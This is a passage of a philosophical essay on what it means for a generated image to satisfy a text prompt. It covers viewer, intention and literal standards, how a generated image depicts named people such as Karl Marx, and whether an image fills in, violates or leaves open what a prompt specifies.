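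However, viewers who are competent in this sense still disagree. *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes three Swiss raters who judged the coherence of an image of "a person in Switzerland". The two French speakers gave it 5 and 4 out of 5, and the German speaker gave it 1. The study chose this case for its high disagreement, but all three raters presumably knew what people in Switzerland look like. Nayak and colleagues also found that raters in different countries tended to complain about different things. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments were about things the prompt had stated. In Japan and Iran, only about a third were, and most of the rest were about things the prompt had left unsaid, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes.

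When viewers disagree, it seems better to say that an image can satisfy a prompt for one audience and not for another than to side with the majority, since a majority verdict depends on which viewers were asked. *Culture in Action* (2025) already ties the judgment to an audience by asking how well an image shows an activity "in your country".

Judging an image by what viewers can see in it requires choosing the viewers, and that choice depends on who asked for the picture and why. A restaurant in Kraków that wants a picture of pierogi for its menu needs one that Poles will accept. A teacher in Toronto making a worksheet about food may only need one that her pupils will accept. They could type the same prompt and get the same image, and testing either audience's eyesight or knowledge would not show which audience matters.

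## The view that the requester's intention decides

On the intention view, an image satisfies a prompt if it matches what the requester meant. This explains how the same picture of pierogi could suit the teacher in Toronto but not the restaurant owner in Kraków, although both typed the same words. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. If someone who asks for a family having breakfast wants the picture for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food. The view also allows for people who choose their words badly.

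### What speakers mean and what sentences mean

The view owes most to Paul Grice, a philosopher of language who in 1957 distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. Ben Blumson's *Defining Depiction* gives the example of someone who says, "Smith is a fine friend," just after Smith has insulted them. The sentence means that Smith is a good friend, but the speaker means that he is a bad one. Speakers can also mean more than their sentences do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone who says that a man hasn't been convicted of a crime yet often implies that he has committed one.

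*PromptSculptor* (2025) discusses the prompt "A birthday painting for a friend who is like a lion". Read literally, it doesn't require the painting to show a lion, or even the friend, who is only the recipient. The paper's system treats the lion as a metaphor for qualities such as strength and courage and expands the prompt to suit, which is probably closer to what the requester meant.

Grice defined speaker meaning roughly as follows: a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to have an effect on an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. For an assertion the effect is usually a belief, and for a command it is an action. A prompt is a kind of command, so the requester intends the program to produce a certain kind of image by recognising that she wants one. The definition concerns only what the requester intends, so it can apply even if programs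 can't recognise intentions. But someone who thinks of the program as a machine for turning words into pictures may not intend it to recognise anything, and the definition would need loosening to cover her.

The condition about recognition excludes some of what people want. In Grice's example, a murderer leaves another man's handkerchief, stained with the victim's blood, for the police to find. He intends them to believe that the other man did it, but he doesn't mean this by leaving the handkerchief, because he is hiding his intention. Suppose a generator won't draw Mickey Mouse, and someone asks it for "a cheerful cartoon mouse in red shorts" in the hope of getting him anyway. On Grice's definition, the requester doesn't mean Mickey Mouse, even though that is what he wants, so an image of some other mouse would match what he meant and still disappoint him.

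### From words to pictures

Catharine Abell and Blumson both extend Grice's account to pictures. Viewers work out a picture-maker's intentions from what the picture resembles, whereas listeners normally rely on the conventional meanings of a speaker's words. On Blumson's version, the Mona Lisa depicts Lisa because Leonardo intended viewers to notice that it resembled her in certain respects, and to infer from this that he wanted to affect them in some way, for example by getting them to believe she smiled.

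Abell and Blumson disagree about whether a picture can depict something by accident. Abell thinks that a drawing meant to show a slim man can depict a fat man if it looks more like one. Blumson denies that a picture can depict anything without a suitable intention, and he also requires the intention to succeed. In *Depiction and Intention*, he imagines a madman who scribbles on a page and sincerely believes that viewers will recognise a Tibetan landscape. The scribble doesn't depict one because the madman's intention fails.

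Abell and Blumson use the maker's intention to explain what a picture depicts. Neither proposes the intention view of prompts, which uses the requester's intention to set the standard the picture has to meet. A person could accept that view without settling whether a generated image needs a maker's intention to depict anything. A requester who meant a slim man and got a fat one can agree with Abell about what the image depicts and complain because it depicts a fat man.

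### The hidden target in technical work

Engineers often make a similar assumption. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, suppose that each user has a hidden intent, which specifies a desired value for each relevant visual feature, such as "watercolour" for the style. The best prompt is the one whose possible images fit this intent best on average. The user's own prompt is only partial evidence of the intent. Taken literally, this assumes that the user has already decided on every feature that matters and won't change her mind.

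The assumption is useful because it turns "that's not what I wanted" into a quantity that a program can try to reduce. It also lets the program measure the value of asking the user a question by how much her answer should improve the best available image.

Researchers can test systems without real users. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite what was left as an ordinary request. They treated the full description as what the user wanted and counted how many of the missing details a system restored. A language model that asked no questions restored about 15% of them, which suggests that the request alone was weak evidence of what had been removed.

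Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, assume more cautiously that each interaction has a specific intent "in hindsight", namely the image the user would like to generate at the end. This is easier to believe, because the user needn't know at the start what she will want. But it is a poor standard for judging the first image, which might fail for lacking something the user didn't yet want.

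### Four things that "intention" can name

"Intention" can refer to what the requester's words mean, what she had in mind when she typed them, what she would have answered if asked, or what she accepts when she sees the result. These four can differ. Suppose a father making invitations to his daughter's birthday party types "a birthday cake with a dozen candles".

The words call for twelve candles, but the requester was using "a dozen" loosely and picturing a cake crowded with about twenty-five. If asked how many he wanted, he would have remembered that his daughter is turning eleven and said "eleven". The generator gives him a cake with a single large sparkler, and he likes it so much that he uses it.

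What he had in mind comes closest to speaker meaning but isn't the same thing. He may have pictured the cake on a blue plate without meaning to ask for one. He may also have meant the cake to look edible without thinking about it. *Depiction and Intention* stresses that the intentions relevant to meaning are usually tacit, like those involved in walking or driving, and seldom spelled out beforehand.

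Technical work can slip from one sense to another. Hahn and colleagues' definition is close to what the user accepts on seeing the result, since it refers to the image she wants at the end. Their simulated user, however, has a fixed target image and answers questions about it, which is closer to what a person would have said if asked. The two senses agree in the simulation because the target never changes, but for the father they lead to different images, one with a single candle and the other with eleven.

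### Details the requester hasn't decided

People often have no preference about a detail. The father, for example, may not care whether the icing is white or pink. For *reComposer*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) interviewed three people who build or teach image-generation tools and concluded that creators rarely begin with a fully specified picture. They then designed a tool that lets users deliberately leave some decisions to the model.

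Intentionalists can reply that what the requester meant fits a set of images, some with white icing and some with pink. In the notation above, U is the same for both colours. The objection would be serious if an intention had to be a complete mental picture.

An undecided requester is a harder case than an indifferent one. Suppose the father hasn't thought about the colour of the icing but would care if he did. Giving both colours the same value would be wrong, because he may soon prefer one, but giving them different values would credit him with a preference he doesn't have yet. The most reasonable view is that either colour satisfies the prompt, since nothing he meant rules it out, and he can ask for a change later.

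Some researchers assume a hidden target only in cases where that assumption fits. *GenIR* (2025), which is about finding existing images rather than generating new ones, covers only searchers who have already seen the image they want and remember at least part of it. *Expandora* (2025) distinguishes designers who are refining a clear idea from those who are exploring broad or unclear possibilities. Assuming a hidden target makes sense for the first group, but the second group may not have one.

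### Changing one's mind on seeing the image

One participant in the study by Wen and colleagues began with a 21-word request for a large, bright bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. The system alternated between generating images and asking multiple-choice questions illustrated with pictures. After six rounds of images, the prompt was 160 words long and included pastel murals, pop art and strips of light under the furniture. Wen and colleagues concluded that some of these wishes had emerged as the participant compared pictures, and that their system helps people form intentions as well as express them. This conclusion fits poorly with their own model, in which the intention, θ*, exists from the start. A participant's comment, "It helped me tease out details I had not thought of", could support either the conclusion or the model.

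Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, asked 29 people to make collages about a person or kind of person of their choice, using four interfaces. Participants described the image they were adding as an expansion of their original intention only 3% of the time with a plain interface, but 21% of the time with one that first offered them competing interpretations of their prompt, drawn from Wikipedia articles on contested subjects. The researchers designed that interface to challenge people's assumptions, so 21% is probably high for ordinary use. Still, what people end up intending seems to depend partly on what they are shown.

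One possible reply is that an intention can come after the image. *Depiction and Intention* retells how the painter Apelles couldn't get the lather on a horse's mouth right and threw his sponge at the painting in frustration. The sponge happened to leave the mark he wanted. Blumson argues that the painting depicts lather because Apelles then formed a new intention and left the mark where it was. Similarly, the father could be said to intend the sparkler once he decides to keep it.

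This may be right about what the painting depicts, but it makes satisfying a prompt too easy. If accepting an image were enough, nobody could knowingly accept an image that differed from what they had asked for, yet people often do. Similarly, a waiter who mistakenly brings chicken to a diner who ordered fish has got the order wrong, even if the diner is delighted with the chicken.

A better reply is to go by what the requester meant when she typed the prompt. The sparkler then fails the father's prompt even though he prefers it, and a first image of the bedroom without murals could satisfy the first prompt, because nobody had yet asked for murals or wanted them. This version is harder to test, because asking users whether they are happy with the final image doesn't show whether it matches what they meant at the start.

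### Holding people to their words

Suppose someone who wants a frightening poster types "man eating shark", without a hyphen, and gets an image of a man eating a shark steak in a restaurant. An intentionalist would say that the image fails because the requester meant a shark that eats people, though the failure may be his own fault. A literalist, who thinks that the words decide, would say that the image satisfies the prompt but the prompt fails to express what he wanted. The case is like one in which Anscombe's shopper buys everything on the list, but whoever wrote the list put "butter" and meant margarine.

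There are good reasons to judge an image by the prompt's wording. Anyone can read a prompt, but intentions are harder to check, and Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate their score without knowing the user's intent. Going by the wording is also fairer to whoever does the work. An illustrator who draws exactly what the brief describes has a good claim to her fee, even if the client imagined something else.

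The literalist view also has some philosophical support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes an alternative to theories like Grice's that appeals to the social and normative side of language instead of speakers' mental states. A literalist could so argue that typing "a dozen" commits the father to twelve, much as bidding a thousand pounds at an auction commits a bidder who meant a hundred.

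Following the words also protects people with unusual requests. A system that drew what most people would mean might treat "a horse riding an astronaut" as a mistake and put the astronaut on top. Intentionalists can fairly reply that this would get Marcus's intention wrong, since he meant the horse to be the rider. But the system could have avoided the error by following his words.

Strict literalism doesn't handle the friend who is like a lion very well, and Grice's account suggests a compromise. One objection to Grice's account involves a madman who believes that "gleeg gleeg gleeg" is English for "it's snowing in Tibet". He intends his listeners to understand this, but they can't, and *Depiction and Intention* concludes that a speaker means something by his words only if his intention succeeds. One could similarly require an image to match what the requester meant if a competent reader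 who knew the context could work that out from the prompt.

The lion passes this test, and so does the shark if the man has mentioned that he is making a poster for a horror film. The father's twenty-five candles don't pass, because nobody would get twenty-five from "a dozen". A reader who knew only the prompt would expect twelve, but one who also knew the daughter was turning eleven might reasonably wonder whether the father had miscounted. The compromise therefore needs a limit on how much the reader may know about the requester, and Grice's distinction doesn't supply one.

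## What makes a generated image a picture of a named person

Suppose someone types "a portrait of Karl Marx" and gets a heavy man with thick grey hair, a huge beard and a black frock coat. Someone else types "a portrait of an actor who looks exactly like Karl Marx" and happens to get the same image. It seems natural to say that the first person has a picture of Marx and the second has a picture of an actor who never existed. The images are identical, so this difference can't come from how they look.

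The puzzle also arises for ordinary portraits. Terrone, in *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction*, imagines two portraits that look exactly alike, each of a different twin in the same posture against the same background. On the truth view, the difference in who is depicted matters a lot, because "a portrait of Karl Marx" calls for a scene with Marx himself in it, and an image of a lookalike has the wrong singular content (the individual it is of). On the viewer view, it is hard to distinguish an image of Marx from an image of the lookalike, because anyone who knows Marx's face can see him in both.

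### The standard of correctness

Wollheim's standard of correctness is supposed to settle such cases by separating what a picture depicts from whatever else people can see in it. He said that he normally saw Henry VIII in Holbein's portrait, but that after too many old films he might see the actor Charles Laughton instead. That would be a mistake, because Holbein intended people to see Henry. Newall gives a similar example in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*. He can see a friend's face in a portrait by Pontormo, but the portrait depicts the Florentine nobleman Pontormo meant people to see.

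Photographs don't fit this rule. Newall points out that a snapshot can depict a relative whose head bobs up at the wrong moment, and that a camera can go off by accident and still take a picture of whatever is in front of it. In *Explaining Depiction*, Hopkins imagines a spy satellite photographing a new kind of weapon that nobody at base has ever thought of. The photograph depicts the weapon because the weapon caused the marks. Hopkins can also see the tennis player John McEnroe in a photograph of McEnroe's brother, but the photograph depicts the brother, because McEnroe played no part in causing it.

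For a picture to depict something, Hopkins requires either an intention or a causal link of the kind that cameras provide. If a weapon fired at a satellite and the blast happened to scorch a likeness of the weapon onto the satellite's film, the weapon would have caused the marks, but not in the required way. Elsewhere, Hopkins tried to explain photographs by intention too, arguing that the camera's designer intends it to depict whatever it points at. Newall replies that people all over the world understand photographs without knowing what the designer intended.

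Lopes proposes that both kinds of picture depict the source of the information in them. Newall objects that this standard counts too many things as depicted. Michelangelo's drawings for the Libyan Sibyl on the Sistine ceiling show a male model, and some of the man's physique probably survives in the fresco, but it would be absurd to say the fresco depicts him. Newall's own rule is that a picture depicts what its method of production can reliably convey. A camera reliably conveys what was in front of it, whereas a painter reliably conveys only what she means to. A doctor who had to diagnose someone from pictures would therefore prefer an amateur's photographs to an artist's drawings.

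### Why generated images fit neither standard easily

The person who typed "Karl Marx" intended people to see Marx, as a painter of Marx would. The painter has to know what Marx looked like and put the beard and brow in the right places, but the requester needs only the name. Even if she believed that Marx was a thin man with a moustache, the generated image would still show his beard.

Marx wasn't in front of a camera for this picture either, although photographs of him presumably helped train the generator. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, Magnus (2023) asks how much generating such an image resembles photography. He starts from the philosopher Kendall Walton's claim that photographs are transparent, meaning that someone who looks at a photograph of Abraham Lincoln literally sees Lincoln. Walton holds this partly because Lincoln's appearance in the photograph depends on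 how he looked, not on what the photographer believed about him. A painted portrait does depend on the painter's beliefs, so in Walton's view people don't see Lincoln through it.

Magnus asked a version of Stable Diffusion for Lincoln in a funny hat and got a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. Neither Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln's face nor the engineers' affected the result. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the training photographs would have shown it, and the generated nose would have looked different. By this test, the image belongs with photographs, because it depends on Lincoln's actual face rather than on anyone's beliefs about it.

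Magnus disputes that conclusion using a second test of Walton's, which critics have mostly overlooked. People who look at things directly, or in photographs, confuse things that look alike, such as houses and barns. People who rely on verbal descriptions can also confuse things whose names are alike, such as a house and a hearse. Image generators can make both kinds of error. When Magnus asked for "Ehbruham Lynkon", he got a man who didn't look much like Lincoln. In his blog post *AI can't let me see Karl Marx*, he reports that Midjourney reliably drew Marx for "Karl Marx", but that "karl marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a doorknob and a scruffy man in glasses. He concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

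Those generators are now old, and a system with a prompt rewriter (a language model that expands the prompt before the image is generated) would probably correct the spelling. But Marx's appearance would still reach the image through his name. Magnus sets aside the question of what generated images depict, but this dependence on the name matters to that question. A camera records whoever is in front of it, whatever he is called, while a generator depends on captions, which can attach a name to the wrong face. August Diehl played Marx in the 2017 film *The Young Karl Marx*. If enough stills from it were captioned "Karl Marx", some images generated from that name would get some of their facial features from Diehl. A purely causal standard would seem to make those images partly pictures of Diehl, which is hard to believe.

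Newall's rule gives a more plausible result, although he wasn't discussing generators. If a prompt names a very famous person, such as Marx, a good generator reliably conveys his rough appearance, so the image can depict him. The generator doesn't reliably convey how he looked on a particular afternoon, or whether Lincoln owned a funny hat. A generated portrait is thus a bit like a passport photograph, which Terrone describes as showing what an individual looks like regardless of any particular situation. But if the requester names her aunt, whose photographs were never in the training data, the generator conveys nothing reliable about the aunt. The rule therefore implies that whether a generator can depict someone from a name alone depends largely on how famous the person is, which is odd for a theory of depiction but describes generators fairly well.

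### Masotti's three routes

Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, argues that generated images are strong counterexamples to the intentional standard, the view that a picture depicts something only if its maker had a relevant intention about it. A simple case seems to support him. Someone asks for "a Victorian economist at his desk" and gets an image that looks unmistakably like Marx. The requester may never have heard of Marx, and nobody else intended him to appear in this image, but most people would call it a picture of Marx.

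An intentionalist could reply that Marx is like Michelangelo's model. On this view, the generator used his features to make up an economist, and the result depicts nobody in particular. This reply is more convincing when the person who modelled is hard to recognise. If the requester put the image on the cover of a book praising free trade, readers would recognise Marx and wonder why he was there, and saying that the image shows an unspecified economist would not be a good explanation.

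Masotti considers three ways of dealing with generated images and thinks none of them works. One is to adopt a theory of depiction that doesn't require intention. He objects that generated images are serious counterexamples to these theories too, and that the theories already had well-known problems. The prompt about the actor suggests how such a counterexample might work. The image of the actor is as recognisable as the image of Marx, and it probably owes its beard to the same training photographs, so neither recognition nor causal history explains why only one is of Marx.

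Another option is to keep intention but change which intentions count. Masotti examines several versions and doubts them all. The most obvious candidate, the requester's intention, gives the right answer for Marx and the actor but not for the economist. One could instead appeal to the developers, who intend their program to draw whatever the prompt names, as Hopkins does with the camera designer. This doesn't help with the economist either, because that prompt names nobody.

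The remaining option is to deny that generated images depict anything. People would see Marx in the image, much as they see faces in clouds, but the image wouldn't be a picture of him or of anyone else. This avoids the counterexamples, but it also means no generator has produced a portrait of Marx or a picture of a doctor. Masotti objects that the view has counterintuitive consequences, including for ethics.

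Deepfake pornography is probably the clearest case. The philosopher Claire Benn argues that an image can be "of us" in two ways, and that deepfakes can be of us in both. She wants to explain why the person who appears in such an image has an objection to it that other people don't have. Anyone who thinks the image depicts nobody has to explain that objection differently, perhaps by saying that someone misused the victim's photographs. But the victim would probably mind almost as much if someone produced an equally good likeness by describing her face in great detail, without using any photographs of her.

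In *Deepfakes and depiction*, Pierini (2023) argues that a deepfake depicts its subject only insofar as its creator intends it to, because the creator has about as much intentional control as someone making a drawing or a painting. He extends these claims to images from text-to-image generators such as DALL-E. The comparison with painting is convincing when someone chooses a politician's face and puts it on a particular body, but less so when someone types five words and takes the first result.

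However, a requester can control whom a picture is of without controlling much else. She can decide that the head should be Marx's without choosing its angle. So Pierini's view holds up well for prompts that contain a name, and Masotti's challenge is most troubling for prompts without one, like the one about the economist. Pierini also explains why photorealistic images cause trouble when people other than the requester see them. These viewers can't be sure which standard applies, so someone might take the generated Marx for a newly discovered photograph and conclude that he once owned that coat.

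### Does a prompt work like a title?

If the name in a prompt helps determine whom an image is of, the prompt seems to work like a title. Walton (2011), in *Pictures, Titles, Depictive Content*, argues that titles often affect what pictures depict. On his theory, pictures are props in games of make-believe. Someone looking at a Rubens landscape imagines seeing a farm cart, and imagines that her looking at the canvas is looking at the cart. The picture depicts a cart because people are supposed to use it this way.

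Walton gives the example of Paul Klee's *The Singer of the Comic Opera*. Anyone can see that it shows a woman, but viewers learn only from the title that she is a singer, and Klee could have called it *Dressed for Church*. Viewers who know the title imagine seeing a singer and may look for theatrical gestures. Walton concludes that the marks depict a singer with the title's help. He contrasts this with Bruegel's *Fall of Icarus*, which represents Icarus's fall without depicting it, because viewers see only his legs sticking out of the water and don't imagine seeing him fall.

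Walton also asks whether the title itself matters or only the intention behind it. He thinks there is usually no answer, because the two nearly always agree. With a generated image they can easily differ. The requester might ask for a picture of Marx and post the result with the caption "My great-grandfather, Leipzig, 1880", and people who never saw the prompt would take the caption as the title. Terrone thinks that the standard that applies to a picture is a public norm, which titles and labels make explicit and which a community can redefine when it no longer knows what the maker intended. With old paintings this may take centuries, but a generated image can be separated from its prompt the first time someone copies it. The new caption may change what the image depicts for its new audience, but not whether the image satisfied the prompt, which depends on whom the requester was naming when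 she typed it.

A prompt also differs from a title because it helps produce the image. When the prompt works, the word "Marx" both identifies whom the image should depict and brings his features into it. The requester who typed "karl marks" was still referring to Marx, but the prompt produced a jar of ointment that has nothing to do with him.

On Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to a person through a chain of earlier uses that leads back to that person, so a prompt can refer to Marx even if its writer misspells his name or has false beliefs about him. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch gives a Kripkean argument that proper names in text written by language models also refer. If he is right, a prompt rewriter that turns "the author of *Capital*" into "Karl Marx, elderly, with a full beard" has also named Marx.

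Naming Marx doesn't guarantee a picture of him, however. Hopkins argues that pictures can misrepresent their subjects only up to a point. A picture that gave the Eiffel Tower only the properties of Big Ben would no longer depict the Eiffel Tower, although it might represent it in some other way. By the same reasoning, putting Marx's name under the jar of ointment wouldn't make it a portrait of him.

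### St Anne, whose face nobody knows

This limit on misrepresentation causes a problem when nobody knows what the subject looked like. Hopkins discusses a typical Leonardo drawing of St Anne, the mother of the Virgin Mary. The drawing may simply show a woman from the front, and Anne may have looked completely different. Hopkins thinks the drawing depicts a woman and represents Anne in some non-pictorial way.

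His main reason is that he thinks viewers need only general competence with pictures and knowledge of what the subject looks like to understand what a picture depicts. Nobody, including Leonardo, could have told from the woman's face that she was Anne, so viewers of the drawing need a title or some other clue. Hopkins argues that if the drawing did depict Anne, there would be two quite different kinds of depiction, which people understood in different ways. He admits that it is tempting to say the drawing depicts her, but he doesn't think the temptation is strong enough to justify saying so.

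Walton's account suggests a different answer. He observes that pictures with suitable titles have helped to spread myths about how Socrates and Jesus looked. Viewers of such pictures of Jesus probably imagine recognising him, although they couldn't have recognised the real man by the same features. Walton thinks it reasonable to say that these pictures depict Jesus as Jesus. He adds that a single picture of a distinctive-looking man, titled "Socrates", might be enough to start a fiction of this kind.

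This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone who types "a portrait of St Anne". Neither philosopher thinks the image has to match Anne's real face, and nobody could check whether it did. The requester can reasonably expect a woman who would pass for Anne in the tradition they have in mind, perhaps an older woman teaching a girl to read. Hopkins would say that the image depicts this woman and represents Anne, and the requester probably wants nothing more.

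The same leniency shouldn't extend to everyone whose face is missing from the training data. If someone asks for a picture of her aunt by name and gets a picture of a stranger, the image is wrong even if the stranger is said to "represent" the aunt, because the aunt has a face and her family know it.

### What the name requires

When people know what the named person looks like, a reasonable test has two parts. The requester must have been using the name for that person, and people who know the person's appearance must be able to recognise the person in the image without being told who it is. The portrait of Marx passes both parts. The jar of ointment fails the second. The image of the actor would pass the second, but the requester didn't ask for Marx. The prompt for the economist didn't specify a particular person, and Marx was a Victorian economist, among other things, so the image arguably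 satisfies the prompt, even though it doesn't suit the book about free trade.

This test gives the requester's intention a smaller role than the intention view does. When more than one person has the same name, the requester's intention settles which of them the name refers to, but it doesn't turn everything the requester hoped for into a requirement. Someone who types "Michael Jordan" and means the computer scientist may well get the basketball player. The image is of the wrong man, but the requester can hardly blame the generator, since nothing in the prompt pointed to the computer scientist.

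The test doesn't require the likeness to come from the person. Suppose someone asks for a picture of her aunt, and the generator, which has no information about the aunt, happens to produce a woman who looks exactly like her. The relatives all recognise the aunt in it. It would be pedantic to tell them that the prompt had failed, though a strict causal theorist would say that the image isn't a picture of her. The missing causal link matters if the family want to use the image as evidence. A photograph could show them a scar they had forgotten, whereas they can trust this image only where it agrees with what they already remember.

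Some prompts fall between the cases of Marx and St Anne. In April 1882, in Algiers, Marx had his photograph taken and then had a barber shave off his beard. No known photograph shows him without it afterwards. If someone asks for "Karl Marx the day after his visit to the barber", a generator can base the eyes and forehead on earlier photographs, but it has to make up the chin. People could still judge the upper half of the face as a likeness of Marx, but they could judge the lower half only on whether it is believable.

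## The difference between filling in a prompt and violating it

Every generated image shows more than anyone asked for, and Marx's chin is an extreme case. Usually nobody minds. If someone asks for a doctor talking to a nurse at a desk, a generator that makes the desk steel has filled in a detail, while one that shows the two asleep has violated the prompt. Many cases are less clear, especially those involving unrequested objects, vague words, or things the picture leaves out of sight.

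### Why a picture shows more than its prompt

Hopkins argues in *Explaining Depiction* that the properties a picture depicts must be reasonably determinate, so no picture shows simply a table. He also argues that pictures show everything from some point of view. For example, Ingres painted Louis-François Bertin from the front, and Magritte painted himself from behind in some of his self-portraits. Nobody can draw a chair without making one part of it nearer than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hyman supports the claim about point of view by pointing out that if a picture showed something from no point of view, people could discover new sides of the thing by walking around the picture, as they can with a free-standing statue.

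Few prompts mention a viewpoint, so the generator usually has to choose one. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, note that film-makers shoot people from low down to make them look powerful. A hospital that wanted a friendly poster might reject a picture of the doctor seen from below, even though it shows her talking to a nurse, as the prompt asked.

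These requirements have limits. Hopkins thinks that no picture depicts a table of completely determinate shape, since the detail a picture can depict is always limited. The viewpoint can be vague too. A child's drawing may show a house from the front rather than the side, but from no more definite position than that.

### What pictures leave open

Lopes calls a picture committal about a property if it shows its subject as having that property or as lacking it, and non-committal otherwise. A picture can be non-committal because something else it shows hides the property, as the beard hides the chin in his example. It can also omit the property, as a pencil sketch may omit the colour of a woman's eyes.

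A stick figure leaves almost everything about a person unspecified. It shows roughly how someone is standing and where her arms are, but not her age, her hair colour or whether she is wearing a coat. Nobody takes its thin lines and missing clothes to mean that the person is extremely thin and naked.

Philosophers of mind debated how much pictures can leave open because they wanted to know whether people imagine things by having pictures in their heads. Daniel Dennett argued in 1969 that people don't. He thought an image of a striped tiger must show a definite number of stripes, whereas people can imagine a striped tiger without imagining any particular number. Ned Block replied that Dennett was treating all pictures like photographs, when many drawings leave such details open.

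Even a drawing with clear stripes can leave their total number open. Fink (2019), in *How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams?*, counts 13 stripes in a drawing of the cartoon character Tony the Tiger. But the back of Tony's head and the lower part of his body are out of sight, so he may have more. He may also have fewer, because two of the 13 could be the ends of a single stripe that runs around behind him.

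The drawing would clearly satisfy the prompt "a striped tiger" and clearly violate "a tiger with three stripes". If the prompt were "a tiger with thirteen stripes in all", you couldn't determine from the drawing whether it had been satisfied.

### Satisfied, violated or left open

The sets introduced earlier make these verdicts more precise. S contains the scenes compatible with what the image shows. D contains the scenes that make the prompt true and in which the requested things are visible. Leaving aside impossible pictures like Escher's, for which S is empty, there are three possibilities:

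- The image satisfies the prompt if every scene in S is also in D (S ⊆ D).
- The image violates the prompt if no scene in S is in D (S ∩ D = ∅).
- The image leaves the prompt open if some scenes in S are in D and others are not.

An image fills in a prompt when it satisfies the prompt with an S narrower than D. It fills in a particular detail if D includes scenes with and without that detail, but S includes only scenes with it. A steel desk is one such detail, because D also includes scenes with oak desks.

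Because D includes only scenes in which the requested things are visible, the close-up of the doctor's face violates the prompt instead of leaving open whether the prompt is satisfied. This seems right, since the person who asked for an image would say the nurse was missing.

The same classification applies to each part of a prompt. Suppose the prompt "a doctor talking to a nurse at a desk without a lamp" produces an image of a woman of about fifty, in a white coat and stethoscope, speaking across a steel desk to a man in plain blue scrubs. The frame cuts off one end of the desk.

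| Detail | What the prompt requires | What the image shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A doctor | A woman with a white coat and a stethoscope | Satisfied, if her clothes are enough to identify her |
| Nurse | A nurse | A man in scrubs that a surgeon or a porter might also wear | Left open |
| Conversation | The two are talking | She is speaking to him | Satisfied |
| Desk | Both are at a desk | Both are at a steel desk | Satisfied, with the steel filled in |
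| Lamp | No lamp | No lamp in view, but part of the desk is outside the frame | Left open |
| Doctor's age and sex | Nothing | A woman of about fifty | Filled in |
| Doctor's shoes | Nothing | Out of sight behind the desk | Open in both the prompt and the image |

The image as a whole neither satisfies nor violates the prompt, because the man may or may not be a nurse. If he had a badge reading "Nurse" and the whole desk were visible with no lamp on it, the image would satisfy the prompt. If the badge read "Porter", the image would violate it.

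An image satisfies a whole prompt exactly when it satisfies every part, but it can violate the whole prompt without violating any single part. Suppose the prompt asks for a doctor and a nurse, and the image shows only one person, whose clothes would suit either. The image leaves open whether a doctor is in view and whether a nurse is, so it violates neither requirement. But assuming that nobody is both, no scene in S has a doctor and a nurse in view, so the image violates the prompt.

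Hutchinson and colleagues suggest a more demanding ideal, in which an image is better, other things being equal, if it is consistent with all and only the scenes that the text is consistent with. In the notation above, S would equal D, and the image would fill in nothing. They suggest getting closer to this by blurring the background, turning people away from the viewer or drawing stick figures.

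Two stick figures at a desk would leave open the doctor's age, sex and skin colour, as the prompt does, but they would also leave open whether either of them was a doctor. Adding a stethoscope could help, but in general, the less an image shows of people's appearance, the fewer ways it has to show who they are. Hutchinson and colleagues admit that matching the text's openness is often extremely difficult or impossible. They suggest instead producing several images that differ in the details the text leaves open, so that each image fills in those details but the set as a whole doesn't favour one version.

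They want images to show clearly everything the text specifies. If a prompt asks for eight tall buildings, they think viewers should be able to count all eight. A skyline with six visible towers and a bank of fog that might hide two more wouldn't be good enough, although nothing in it contradicts the prompt.

### Underspecified prompts and ambiguous prompts

All this assumes that the prompt has one meaning, and therefore one D. In *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) discuss prompts that can lead to several different pictures, and give three kinds of example. In "an elephant and a bird flying", the syntax leaves it unclear whether the elephant is flying. In "a picture of cricket", "cricket" could mean an insect or a game. "Doctor talking to a nurse" doesn't specify whether either person is male or female.

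Mehrabi and colleagues call all three ambiguous, but the doctor example is better described as underspecified. The prompt has a single meaning, and its D includes doctors of both sexes, so an image of either a male or a female doctor can satisfy it. "Cricket" has two meanings, each with its own D. A picture of a batsman satisfies the prompt on one meaning and violates it on the other, so nobody can judge the picture until someone chooses a meaning.

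Mehrabi and colleagues' own collection of prompts supports the distinction. It contains 1,200 prompts and lists 4,690 possible interpretations of them, such as "the elephant is flying" and "the elephant is not flying". For 355 of the prompts, the uncertainty is about people's identities. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every interpretation for cases like these, as one would expect if each of these prompts has one meaning that generators can fill in endlessly many ways, rather than a fixed number of meanings.

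The elephant is a mixture of the two. On one reading, the elephant and the bird are both flying. On the other, the prompt describes only the bird as flying and leaves open what the elephant is doing. Strictly speaking, an image of a flying elephant beside a flying bird satisfies both readings, but it would still surprise a requester who wanted an ordinary elephant, because people don't expect elephants to fly unless someone mentions it.

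Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish linguistic ambiguity from missing detail more consistently. One of their ambiguous examples is a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard, where either animal or both might be on the skateboard. An image with both on it would satisfy either reading. Another is "three people holding a large book", which could mean one book or three. Their examples of missing detail include the type of toy in "a tall dark-skinned person with a toy".

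They also mention prompts that are unclear about what sort of picture the requester wants. "A painting of a horse" might mean an image that looks like a painting, or a picture of a room with a framed painting on the wall. This ambiguity is about whether "painting" describes the image or something in the scene.

When a prompt is ambiguous, the requester's intention can settle which meaning counts, as it did with the two Michael Jordans. Here too, someone who wanted the insect but got a batsman has the wrong picture, though they can hardly blame the generator.

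### The cat in the robe

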